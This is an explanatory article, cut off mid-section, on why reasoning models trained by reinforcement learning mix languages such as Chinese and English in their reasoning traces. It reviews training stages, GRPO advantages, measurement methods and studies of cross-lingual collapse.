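# Why reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning switch languages in their reasoning traces

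## Language mixing, and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. The working is usually in the language of the question, but not always. Suppose a user asks in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model starts in English and works out that the least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5 is 60. Then, without comment, it switches to Chinese, though nothing in the question calls for it, to look for multiples of 60 between 1 and 100. It finds that the next one after 60 is 120, which is too large. It then returns to English and gives the answer, 1. The mathematics is correct throughout.

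The *reasoning trace* is the text between the question and the final answer, and the *prompt language* is the language of the question. *Language mixing* means that a trace contains text in a language other than the prompt language, without an instruction to use it. A *switch* is a single point where the text changes from one language to another, so the trace above has two. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin et al., 2025), a study of Chinese-English models, does not count formulas, digits, function names such as sin and cos, or the letters that name the corners of a triangle. These belong to no particular language, and counting them would classify almost any page of Chinese trigonometry as mixed.

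When a model mixes languages, its reasoning switches between languages, but its answer can still be correct and in the language of the prompt. Answering in the wrong language is a different fault. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI warns in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its reasoning model of that name might reason and respond in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

A trace can also be entirely in a language other than the prompt's. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports a clear case, in which averaging the weights of separately trained specialist models produced a merged model that defaulted to English whatever the prompt language. On languages from its training, the merged model reasoned in the prompt language 17 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the test, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for a model that learned from all the languages at once.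 A trace entirely in another language technically meets the definition above but contains no switch, so an explanation must account for a default set before the first word rather than a change partway through. *x1* (2026), which studies a model that adapts its thinking language to the question, makes the same distinction between choosing a language for the whole context and mixing languages sentence by sentence.

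*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) notes that models may switch away from the prompt's language even when explicitly told which language to reason in. The paper's experiments therefore started each trace with prewritten words that restated the language, and this worked reliably. The first few words of a trace seem to influence its language more than an instruction in the prompt does.

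Language mixing differs from what researchers call *language drift*, in which training moves a model's text away from ordinary human language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes drifted text as non-standard or ungrammatical, and occasionally illegible, and gives an example in which the words have also changed their meaning. In a typical mixed trace, each stretch is ordinary English or ordinary Chinese, and a bilingual reader can follow it. Mixing and drift may have a common cause, but a model can show one without the other.

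### From raw text to a reasoning model

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A component called the *tokenizer* cuts text into these tokens. How many tokens an expression takes depends on the tokenizer and the language. Li and colleagues give the example of the English word "undefined", which is one token in the model they studied, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two.

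At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Chinese and English tokens are in the same vocabulary, and no setting fixes the language of a reply. A language switch happens when the software picks a token from another language. The model then continues from text that includes that token. An explanation of language mixing therefore has to show how training made such tokens probable at those points, which could have happened at several stages of training.

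**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token in very large collections of documents. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the paper *DeepSeek-R1* says came from plain web pages and e-books. The result is a *base model*, which is trained to continue text rather than to answer questions. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base mathematics problems, it produced a lot of irrelevant text and often failed to stop, so they disregarded its language switches.

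In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect questions with example responses and train the model to give each response a higher probability, token by token. For a question *x*, trace *z* and answer *y*, training maximises the log-probability of *z* and *y* together, given *x*. The trace in practice counts for more than the answer because it is longer. The model therefore tends to follow the language pattern of its example traces, whether they use one language or mix several. Li and colleagues point out that people usually choose the examples to be readable, which makes them mostly monolingual.

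**Fine-tuning on human preferences** needs no ideal response, only a judgement about which of two responses is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the language model then learns to write what the reward model scores highly. The judge need not be a person. For the helpfulness of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model of its own compare the responses, four times for each pair, and built the reward model from 66,000 pairs. It also restricted the helpfulness score to the final summary, so as not to interfere with the reasoning. A score of that kind can discourage an answer in two languages and leave a trace in two languages alone. (The company's separate harmlessness score did cover the trace, but it was looking for dangerous content.)

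**Distillation** is supervised fine-tuning on example responses from another model, the *teacher*. DeepSeek-AI used it to train several smaller models to reason like its large one. The model being trained, the *student*, learns the teacher's style as well as its reasoning, so a small model may mix languages without having gone through reinforcement learning. Its mixing is then evidence about the teacher's text rather than about its own rewards.

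**Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward** is the stage that produced today's reasoning models. With no example trace to copy, the model writes its own responses to a question with a known answer. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful responses more probable. For mathematics, the reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. For programming problems, test cases check the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts this method, which reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer, with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the likelihood of an expert's trace.

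In practice, rewards seldom depend only on correct answers. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags. That reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning.

### How one group of responses changes the model

DeepSeek-AI's training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares a model's responses to the same question. The model writes a group of *G* responses, and each receives a reward *r*. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

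$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more probable in future and a negative one makes it less so. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each question, but four are enough to see the arithmetic. Take the question about divisibility by 3, 4 and 5 again, with invented responses:

| Response | Languages of the trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
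|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | English, Chinese, English | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | English | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| D | English, Chinese, English | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the two right responses, A and B, each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones, C and D, each get −1. The Chinese passages in B and D don't affect this calculation. But the advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes the Chinese in B more probable along with everything else in B, and the Chinese in D less probable.

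The scaling matters when successes are rare. If only B had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving B an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A single correct response to a hard question is therefore strongly reinforced, whether it was lucky or skilful and whatever language it is in. If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the correctness reward provides no training signal.

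The full method restrains changes to the model in two ways. It limits how much a response can gain from one update, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty could in principle preserve the model's old language habits, since mixing languages would increase the penalty if the reference copy rarely mixed them. The penalty was a weak constraint in DeepSeek-AI's runs, because the company gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

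Developers combine these stages in different orders. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from pretraining straight to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, then reinforcement learning, then a larger round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning again. These combinations make it hard to tell from the finished model which stage produced a behavior. Li and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as the critical stage, but they call that claim preliminary because the models they compared had usually been through supervised fine-tuning too.

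### The guesses of January 2025

Most users first encountered the question with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had not published how it trained the model. On 5 January 2025, an X user under the name Nero asked why o1 was thinking in Chinese, according to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*. Four days later, Rishab Jain asked the same about o1 pro, after a conversation of more than five messages with no Chinese in it. TechSpot collected similar reports, in which the reasoning began in English, switched to Chinese, Persian or another language, and ended in an English answer. The tasks ranged from simple counting to complex problems. OpenAI gave neither outlet an explanation, but other people proposed several.

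Jain's post had already suggested that training data had an influence. On 10 January, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, asked whether closed developers were building on open-source material, a field that Chinese groups then dominated. The idea is not far-fetched, because text from one developer's models can end up in another's training data. DeepSeek-AI found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its pretraining data, although this shows text passing from a closed developer to a Chinese one, the opposite of what Delangue asked about.

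Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on 9 January that the newest models often switched to Chinese in the middle of hard reasoning. He pointed to the outside firms that supply laboratories with expert-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding, many of which, he said, are based in China because of cost and the availability of experts. This would place the cause in the fine-tuning examples rather than in pretraining, and would explain why the language was so often Chinese, but not the reports of Persian.

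Others thought the switches might serve a purpose. Rohan Paul, an AI engineer quoted by Gizmodo, proposed that some languages use fewer tokens or suit certain kinds of problem better. Another commentator, Raj Mehta, suggested that o1 works in a shared internal space of language-independent concepts and reasons in whichever language fits the problem most efficiently. Tiezhen Wang, a software engineer at Hugging Face, argued from his own experience. He prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is one syllable, but turns to English for topics like unconscious bias, which he first learned about in English. The arithmetic example is a weak analogy because a model's processing depends on the number of tokens, not syllables. The association between a subject and the language in which one first met it applies to models more easily.

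Matthew Guzdial, an assistant professor at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that a model does not know what language is, or that languages differ: "It's all just text to it." This is a fair description of how a model generates text, since no rule prevents a Chinese token from following an English one, but it doesn't explain why the Chinese token became likely. Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because a network can encode the difference between Chinese and English without anyone having labelled it.

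Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, declined to pick a cause. In remarks reprinted by TechSpot, he said that observations of this kind on a deployed system are "impossible to back up" because outsiders cannot see how the system was built. He was right about o1, since nobody outside OpenAI could test any of the guesses without access to its training data, its rewards or its earlier versions. The situation improved with models whose weights and training recipes were public. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two possible causes for the mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which are that the pretraining data was mostly in Chinese and English and that there was no reward for keeping to one language.

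These suggestions and later research have produced six explanations. The first is that a model pretrained on large amounts of text in two languages can use either one at every step. The second is that the network's middle layers may work in a *pivot language*, whatever the language of the question, and that this language sometimes appears in the trace. The third is that the model may only be imitating its fine-tuning examples, if those were themselves mixed. The fourth is that rewards that ignore whether anyone can read the trace do nothing to keep it in one language. The fifth is a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning selects for mixing because mixed traces more often end in right answers. The sixth is that when one script can express a step in fewer tokens than another, training may come to favour the shorter version.

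## What an explanation has to account for

Testing these explanations requires knowing how often models mix languages, and when. The anecdotes of January 2025 are a poor guide because users posted the cases that surprised them, and most of those had Chinese in the middle of an English trace. In the systematic counts, most mixing occurs when the question is in Chinese and the model switches to English.

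### Which models mix

Li and colleagues made the most useful count for comparing stages of training. They tested two families of models on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school and early undergraduate mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese translation. The models were DeepSeek's and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes the QwQ reasoning models. They used *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the most probable next token.

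| Model | Latest kind of training | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per Chinese problem | Tokens not in Chinese | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
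| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

English questions almost never led to a switch. The highest rate was 0.6 per cent, or three problems out of 500. In one English trace, about an invented currency of Trinkets, Blinkets and Drinkets, QwQ-32B-Preview reached the result of 6 Trinkets in English, confirmed it in a single Chinese sentence, and finished in English. Its Chinese traces mixed the two languages more. Asked in Chinese for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), it wrote that the division would be "undefined", referred several times to the "positive y-axis", and wrote whole clauses in English.

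That lopsidedness is a problem for any explanation based only on the model knowing both languages, since we would then expect switches in both directions. The translation of English problems into Chinese doesn't fully account for it either, because Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview still tended to switch into English on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

Training made a large difference to how often Qwen models switched languages. The rate was lower after fine-tuning and training on human preferences than after pretraining alone, and far higher in the first reasoning model. It fell back to 29.2 per cent in the later QwQ-32B, and Li and colleagues speculate that its developers may have added some constraint on language. The DeepSeek family has no usable baseline, because Li and colleagues disregarded the 32.2 per cent they recorded for DeepSeek-V3-Base.

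Part of the increase could simply come from length, since a longer trace has more places where a switch can happen. Li and colleagues prompted the older models to reason at length for this reason, but the lengths still differed. With traces cut off at 4,096 tokens, the average on Chinese problems was 672 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,580 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 3,420 for QwQ-32B. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every token has the same small chance of starting a switch as in the Instruct model. The share of QwQ-32B-Preview's traces with a switch would then be

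$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^{1580/672} \approx 0.20$$

The actual share was 77.4 per cent, so length explains little of it. For QwQ-32B, the same calculation gives 37 per cent, more than the 29.2 per cent Li and colleagues found. Starting from DeepSeek-V3, it gives 14 per cent for R1 (actual share 27.1) and 11 per cent for R1-Zero (actual share 10.9). The evidence that reasoning training raises the share of mixed traces therefore comes mainly from QwQ-32B-Preview and R1. QwQ-32B did switch more often per problem than the length of its traces would predict, so its extra switches were concentrated in a minority of traces.

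### The puzzle of R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI identified language mixing as a fault of R1-Zero and trained R1 with a *language consistency reward*, an extra reward for keeping the trace in a chosen language. R1 still mixed languages more often than R1-Zero in the count by Li and colleagues, on 27.1 per cent of Chinese problems compared with 10.9 per cent.

Li and colleagues suspect greedy decoding, which is reasonable because it can completely hide a model's strong tendency to mix languages. Suppose that at twenty points in a trace, the best Chinese word has a probability of 90 per cent and an English one has 10 per cent. Greedy decoding picks Chinese all twenty times. Sampling words in proportion to their probabilities would give a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 88 per cent, of at least one English word. The difference also matters for studying what causes mixing, because reinforcement learning uses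 sampled text. Greedy decoding would make every response in a GRPO group the same.

Greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues used it for both R1-Zero and R1. It would have to hide more of R1-Zero's language switches than of R1's, and nobody has shown that it does.

Other figures in the same results agree better with DeepSeek-AI. R1-Zero wrote 0.82 per cent of its tokens outside Chinese, about twice R1's 0.38 per cent. Dividing the switches per problem by the share of problems with a switch gives an average of about two switches per mixed trace for R1-Zero and about sixteen for R1. R1-Zero seems to have switched out of Chinese rarely but for long passages, whereas R1 often inserted just a word or two. Which model "mixes more" depends on whether one counts traces, switches or tokens, and a reader would probably notice R1-Zero's long passages more.

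### Prompt language, difficulty and subject

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered more languages and more kinds of question. They tested R1, six smaller models distilled from R1, QwQ-32B, three models from the later Qwen3 series, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. One test used logic puzzles in six languages. The solver has to work out which of two to eight islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Puzzles with more islanders are harder. The other test used multiple-choice questions on 18 school, college and professional subjects in 15 languages. The models sampled their words, so less probable words could appear.

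The study measures mixing by *entropy*, which is zero when all the text is in one language and rises as other languages take a larger share. If *p* is the share of lines in each language, the formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If traces are 50 per cent English, 20 per cent French and 30 per cent Chinese, the three terms of the entropy are 0.347, 0.322 and 0.361 with natural logarithms, which add up to 1.03. With logarithms to base 2, the total is 1.49. Wang and colleagues do not state which base they used, so their values are best for comparing conditions.

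They also average the language shares over all traces in a test before computing the entropy. A hundred traces that are each half English and half Chinese therefore score the same as fifty entirely English traces and fifty entirely Chinese ones, even though only the first set contains switches. A model that answered every Hindi question with a trace entirely in English would score zero.

Their main finding about prompt languages is that models mix languages most when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. This pattern holds on average, but R1 fits it only loosely. On the puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.48 for French and 0.22 for Hindi, but 0.06 for Arabic and 0.01 for Japanese, both below its 0.08 for Chinese. (If the French traces contained only one other language, an entropy of 0.48 would mean that language filled between 10 and 19 per cent of the lines, depending on the base of the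 logarithm.) The largest distilled model, R1-70B, fits the pattern better, with 0.51 for Arabic, 0.43 for French, 0.18 for Hindi and 0.14 for Japanese, against 0.12 for Chinese and 0.01 for English. R1-70B's Arabic traces contained English, Persian and Chinese.

Entropy also rose with difficulty. For R1-70B, averaged over prompt languages, it was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. For Gemini, the figures were 0.51, 0.74 and 0.84. One exception was the distilled R1-7B, which scored 0.21 in both high-school and college chemistry. Length alone would not produce this rise, because entropy depends on each language's share of the text, not on the total amount. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that longer traces from QwQ-32B-Preview had more switches overall and slightly more per token.

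Science, technology and mathematics questions led to more mixing than the humanities, social sciences and other subjects. Wang and colleagues argue that difficulty is not the reason, because the models' accuracy was not clearly lower in the sciences. Two other possible reasons are technical vocabulary and the way the study handled symbols. Wang and colleagues labelled a line "unknown" when the language classifier was less than 50 per cent confident about it, and they note that such lines usually mixed languages or consisted mostly of symbols. They do not explain how unknown lines enter the entropy calculation. If "unknown" counts as a separate language, college algebra written in only one language could be scored as mixed. This is less of a problem for the logic puzzles, which need much less notation, and there too entropy mostly rose with the number of islanders. The evidence linking mixing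 to difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to subject.

The final answers mostly stayed in the prompt language. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that checks or supervises the answer but not the reasoning. Whatever the reason, a model that reasons partly in English and then answers in Hindi has not lost the ability to write Hindi.

All these results leave out traces that never reached an answer. On the puzzles, Gemini finished only 57 to 71 per cent of its traces, depending on the level, and R1-70B finished 68 to 78 per cent of those in Hindi. If models mix languages more when they get stuck, the published figures are too low for hard questions.

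### What a detector counts

Three methods of measuring which languages a trace uses can give very different results for the same text. Li and colleagues remove formulas from the trace and sort the remaining text into Chinese characters and Latin letters. Wang and colleagues split the trace at its line breaks and label each line using fastText, a program that identifies languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence and reports the share of the trace that is in the prompt's language.

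| Trace | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with one English word inside a sentence | Two switches | Probably a Chinese or "unknown" line | Probably a Chinese sentence |
| English, with one line of French | No switch | One French line | Less than 100% in the prompt language |
| Entirely English, after a Chinese question | No switch, but all tokens outside the prompt language | Zero entropy, if every trace is like this | 0% in the prompt language |

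This is why R1 can mix languages on more than a quarter of Chinese problems in one study and score only 0.08 for Chinese in another. The first count includes many isolated English words that barely affect the second study's score. A method based on Chinese characters and Latin letters would also miss all mixing between French and English.

Language detectors also make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues recorded 95 to 97 per cent English on their multiple-choice test when they asked the questions in English and told the models to think in English. Small departures from 100 per cent in other languages may therefore be detector error.

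Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, identify the language of each word and borrow several measures from research on bilingual speech. Their *code-mixing index* is the proportion of words outside the most common language, leaving out words that belong to no language. Their *integration index* is the proportion of pairs of neighbouring words between which the language changes. In a trace of 80 Chinese and 20 English words, the code-mixing index is 0.20 however the words are arranged. The integration index is 0.02 if the English words form one block in the middle, since the language changes at 2 of the 99 pairs, but 0.40 if each English word stands alone between Chinese words, since it then changes at 40. An explanation of why a model leaves Chinese for a whole paragraph may not explain why it borrows a single noun, and the two indices together can distinguish these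 cases.

Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. They left English out of these measurements because English questions led to so little switching. For most other languages, the mixed-language traces were mainly in English, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to traces mainly in Chinese. None of those three languages shares a script with Chinese, so models do not simply switch to a language similar to the question's. The choice of models may have affected this result, since nine of the 15 came from Chinese developers, and Lin and Jurgens list only English and Chinese as supported languages for those nine. They also contrast their findings with those of Winata and colleagues (2026), who gave a different set of models questions that already mixed languages and found that the models consistently reasoned in English.

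### Newer models

The rates above describe models released between late 2024 and spring 2025, and today's models may behave differently. The evidence for models from late 2025 and 2026 is patchier. For one of their training sets, Lin and Jurgens prompted Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking (September 2025) in languages such as Hindi, Swahili and Igbo and kept the traces that contained more than one language. This model therefore still mixed languages without being told to, but the collection cannot show how often because it includes only mixed traces.

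The 2026 paper *x1* compares its trained model with the model it started from, sentence by sentence, on two sets of mathematics problems. Language mixing increased in about as many samples as it decreased. Nothing in the training encouraged or discouraged mixing, so further training does not always increase it.

Much of the other recent work measures whether a model keeps to a requested language. Zhao and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, a model from spring 2025, to think in German, and only 1 per cent of its reasoning was in German. A prewritten German opening raised that to 59 per cent. *Building Multilingual Bridges* used such openings with the newer Qwen3.5-4B and found that its traces became systematically longer, with many running into the token limit. These experiments show that the models strongly prefer certain reasoning languages, but they do not measure how often the models switch between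 languages.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* reports that drift is increasing in the strongest models. This doesn't show that language mixing is increasing too. The paper suggests that mixing may not count as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages, and its example of drift from GPT-5 is a string of broken English fragments.

### Three questions in one

An explanation of language mixing has to answer three different questions. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" to describe a division in a Chinese sentence. The first question is why an English word was available to the model at all (availability). The second is why the word appeared there and not in the sentence before (timing). The third is why training left the model with this habit, or even strengthened it (persistence).

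The languages in the pretraining data mainly affect which languages a model can use. A model that had never read English could not have written "undefined". But the languages available to a model change little between it and its descendants, while the share of mixed traces rose from 8.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 77.4 per cent in QwQ-32B-Preview. Pretraining could still help explain the direction of the switches if the model learned much more of its mathematics in English than in Chinese.

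A hidden pivot language would also make a particular language available, and it might explain when the model switches. The pivot language might appear where the model's command of the prompt language is weakest. If the model switches to use fewer tokens, switches should come where the other language is shorter. If it imitates its fine-tuning examples, it should switch where they did. These accounts can compete because they predict switches in different places. Each could also be right about some of the switches, since a borrowed technical term and a whole English paragraph need not have the same cause.

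A reward that ignores readability explains why training does not remove language mixing, but does not by itself explain why mixing would increase. If mixed traces lead to correct answers exactly as often as other traces, they make up the same share of rewarded and penalized responses, and the effects on mixing should roughly cancel out over many questions. According to the selection account, mixing steadily increases because mixed traces lead to correct answers more often. Comparing versions of a model saved at successive points in a training run can test this more directly than comparing finished models. Mixing could also increase if it uses fewer tokens and training favours shorter responses. Fine-tuning on examples that mix languages could raise the rate without any reward, because the model learns to copy them.

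Several of these accounts can therefore be true together. DeepSeek-AI attributes mixing in R1-Zero both to the pretraining data, which made it possible, and to the missing language reward, which let it persist, so evidence for one does not count against the other. Training could favour mixed traces only if the reward was permissive, since a large enough penalty for mixing would cancel any advantage they had. The remaining disagreement is over whether training merely tolerated mixing or favoured it, and over what triggers a particular switch.

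## The languages of the pretraining data

The pretraining account needs fewer assumptions than any other explanation of language mixing. Its two assumptions are that a model can switch only into languages it has learned, and that among those it switches into the ones it learned most of. If both hold, the mix of languages in the pretraining data would explain the mix in the reasoning trace.

A model almost certainly needs to have learned a language before it can switch into it. This requirement rules out fewer languages than it seems to, because large web collections contain small amounts of text in very many languages, including ones that the developers never meant to teach. The explanation depends mostly on the claim about the most-learned language, which is ambiguous. "Learned most of" can mean that the model read the most text in a language or that it works best in that language. These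 are usually the same language, but not always.

DeepSeek-AI uses both meanings in *DeepSeek-R1*. It makes a claim about exposure when it tentatively suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because the base model's data was mostly Chinese and English. It makes a claim about ability when it lists R1's limitations, saying that R1 may reason in English about questions in a third language because its base model gets better results in English and Chinese. Testing either claim would have required a second base model with a different mix of languages, and DeepSeek-AI reports no such test. It also noticed that mixing was particularly common during R1's reinforcement learning when the training questions came in several languages. Pretraining alone can't explain this, because it was the same for all the questions.

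### English words in Chinese documents

A corpus that is half Chinese and half English may also contain documents that use both languages. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched an English and a Chinese collection of web pages for such documents. They found Chinese in 0.4 per cent of the English documents and English in just over half of the Chinese ones (the paper gives both 51.2 and 51.6 per cent). About a fifth of the mixed passages in the English collection and a quarter of those in the Chinese one were noise, unrelated to the surrounding text, often because of nonsense text or detection errors.

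Even so, the two collections differ enormously, and in the same direction as the mixing in reasoning traces. A model that learned from documents like these would insert English into Chinese traces far more often than Chinese into English ones. Li and colleagues suggested that models rarely encounter mixed text in pretraining because people mix languages more in speech than in writing. The counts support this for English documents but not for Chinese ones.

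The type of mixing also matters. Whole English sentences made up about 3 per cent of the mixed passages in the Chinese collection. Most of the rest were single words or short terms inside Chinese sentences, often names such as "Microsoft" or "CAR-T", a cancer therapy. A model could learn from such text to write "undefined" or "Cauchy" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, but it would learn much less about switching out of Chinese for a whole paragraph.

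Wang, Li and colleagues also tested how mixed documents affect a model. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese tokens, then replaced the mixed documents with unmixed ones and repeated the training. For a control model, they replaced the same number of documents but kept the mixed ones. Without mixed documents, the model's perplexity on Chinese text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 40.5 to 66.0. A score for how closely its internal representations of English and Chinese sentences matched fell from 0.66 to 0.43.

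Mixed documents therefore help a model connect its languages. The experiment did not address whether they also make it mix languages when it writes. The models were too small to write well, and Wang, Li and colleagues did not train them to reason.

### Language confusion before reasoning models

Earlier language models, which did not produce long reasoning traces, also sometimes wrote in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) called this fault *language confusion* in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* and built a test for it in 15 languages. The models they tested switched to English most often, both for whole sentences and for single words. The researchers expected some switching from base models because pretraining text contains translations and foreign words.

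These results fit the idea that models switch into the language they were trained on most, and fit less well with the idea that they switch because they are weak in the other language. The base models Command R+ and Llama 3 70B showed more language confusion than Command R and Llama 2 70B, although they were stronger overall.

Later training can also affect language switching. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama3-8B often switched whole lines of its responses, mostly to English. The researchers used a version of the same model with multilingual instruction tuning as the standard to match. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the mix of languages in that data can't explain the difference between them.

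### Reinforcement learning that pulls reasoning into English

The most direct evidence about reasoning comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), which describes how a model's reasoning moves into the dominant language of its pretraining during reinforcement learning while its accuracy rises. The paper calls this *cross-lingual collapse*.

The researchers started with three small instruction-tuned models. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train a separate copy of each model on each translation, rewarding only correct answers. They then removed the formulas from the traces and calculated what percentage of the remaining words were in the language of the question. The starting values below are the final values minus the reported changes.

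| Language of the questions | OLMo-2-1B, before → after | Llama-3.2-3B, before → after | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

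OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, switched to English on problems in all five languages. Its accuracy on the Chinese problems rose from 25.5 to 59.8 per cent. A larger OLMo model with 7 billion parameters also switched to English in the two languages tested, Chinese and Korean, while Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90 per cent of its words in the language of the question. This difference between OLMo and the other models supports the pretraining explanation.

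The results for Thai and Ukrainian are harder to explain. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen did the opposite. The paper treats both as languages with little training text, based on earlier work on web data rather than on these models' own training data. It also relies on the developers' descriptions to classify the models as English-dominant or multilingual. Perhaps Llama was trained on unusually little Ukrainian and Qwen on unusually little Thai, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

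Ability before training does not explain the pattern either. Llama started at about 80 per cent accuracy on the English problems, 54 per cent on the Ukrainian and 47 per cent on the Korean. Switching to English could have raised its accuracy more on the Korean problems than on the Ukrainian ones, yet it kept most of its Korean. Qwen started at 74 per cent in English and 35 to 39 per cent in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Ukrainian, and collapsed only in Thai.

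The amount of English each model already wrote is a better guide. Before training, English made up about 16 per cent of the words in Llama's Ukrainian traces and 9 per cent in Qwen's Thai ones, the highest figure for each model among the five languages. However, two cases picked out after the fact are weak evidence, and an appendix to the paper implies that Llama's Ukrainian traces contained almost no English at the start.

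The starting amount of English might matter because GRPO can only reinforce text that the model writes during training, so a model that never writes in English can't be rewarded for it. The researchers tested something close to this by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At the normal setting of 1.0, Llama's Ukrainian share fell to 0.3 per cent. At 0.8, it ended at 81.2 per cent, and accuracy on the Ukrainian problems was 65.6 per cent instead of 70.9. Pretraining may therefore matter by making English likely enough to appear in the first samples, although instruction tuning could have done the same in these models.

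Other experiments changed the training but not the pretraining. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen still wrote 94.0 per cent of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the Korean share fell to 14.5 per cent, and to 2.1 per cent on MATH500, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1 to 46.7 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same easy and hard problems kept the Korean share at about 95 per cent or higher. The pretraining data gave Qwen another language to switch to, but the difficulty of the problems and the training method determined whether it switched.

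The languages of the training questions also mattered. Llama still collapsed into English when it trained on Ukrainian and Korean together, but with Chinese and English questions added, it kept 79.6 per cent of its words in Ukrainian. This result and DeepSeek-AI's observation that questions in several languages led to more mixing can both be true, because a model can avoid collapsing into English and still mix languages within a trace.

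That difference limits what these experiments can explain. The paper's main results concern which language the model uses for a whole trace. In one example, the model worked through a Japanese question about roses and dahlias in a vase entirely in English. The paper also describes some mixed traces, including a Korean one with English headings such as "Initial Investment".

### Which pattern wins

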